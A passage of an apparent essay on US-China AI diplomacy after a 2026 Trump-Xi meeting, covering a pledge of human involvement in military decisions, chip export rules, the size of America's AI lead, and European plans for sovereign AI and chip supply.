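The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that a human should always be involved before any major military operation. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reported in the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account describes a way to check that the other side complies. Requiring human involvement could give soldiers a chance to refuse an order, one of the older protections that automation threatens, but a single officer who approves whatever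 a machine proposes would also meet the requirement.

Nothing Trump and Xi have announced limits model training or concerns what either country gives its residents. At their summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the day they met, and China has threatened countermeasures. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

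Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, but its exact size is unknown. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In September, the leading American model was about 12 points ahead of Xiaomi's on the Artificial Analysis index. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, though he also said China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips. A lead of several months is short enough that a third country can still choose between two suppliers. That lead would matter much more if AI research became fully automated. The commenter who thinks a few months might let one nation outgrow the rest would already find it alarming.

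Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no leading AI company, are trying to avoid depending on American or Chinese suppliers. South Korea is paying for a national model, and Switzerland's public universities have released one. In 2025 the European Commission set out plans for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to raise 20 billion euros for them. Some Europeans want to go further and build an "Airbus for AI". France and Germany began the original Airbus in 1970 because none of Europe's aircraft makers could match Boeing alone, and it now delivers more airliners than Boeing does. Combining weaker producers in this way can give customers another strong supplier to choose from, whereas a merger of the American and Chinese projects would leave them with one fewer.

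A European AI company would answer to courts and governments that the bookkeeper can influence a little, and Washington couldn't switch its models off. But the gigafactories would probably run mostly on Nvidia's chips. If the United States stopped selling them, the chips already in Europe would keep working, but without replacements, models running on them would fall behind within a few years. Europe would have that long to find another supplier or use ASML's machines to bargain for more chips.
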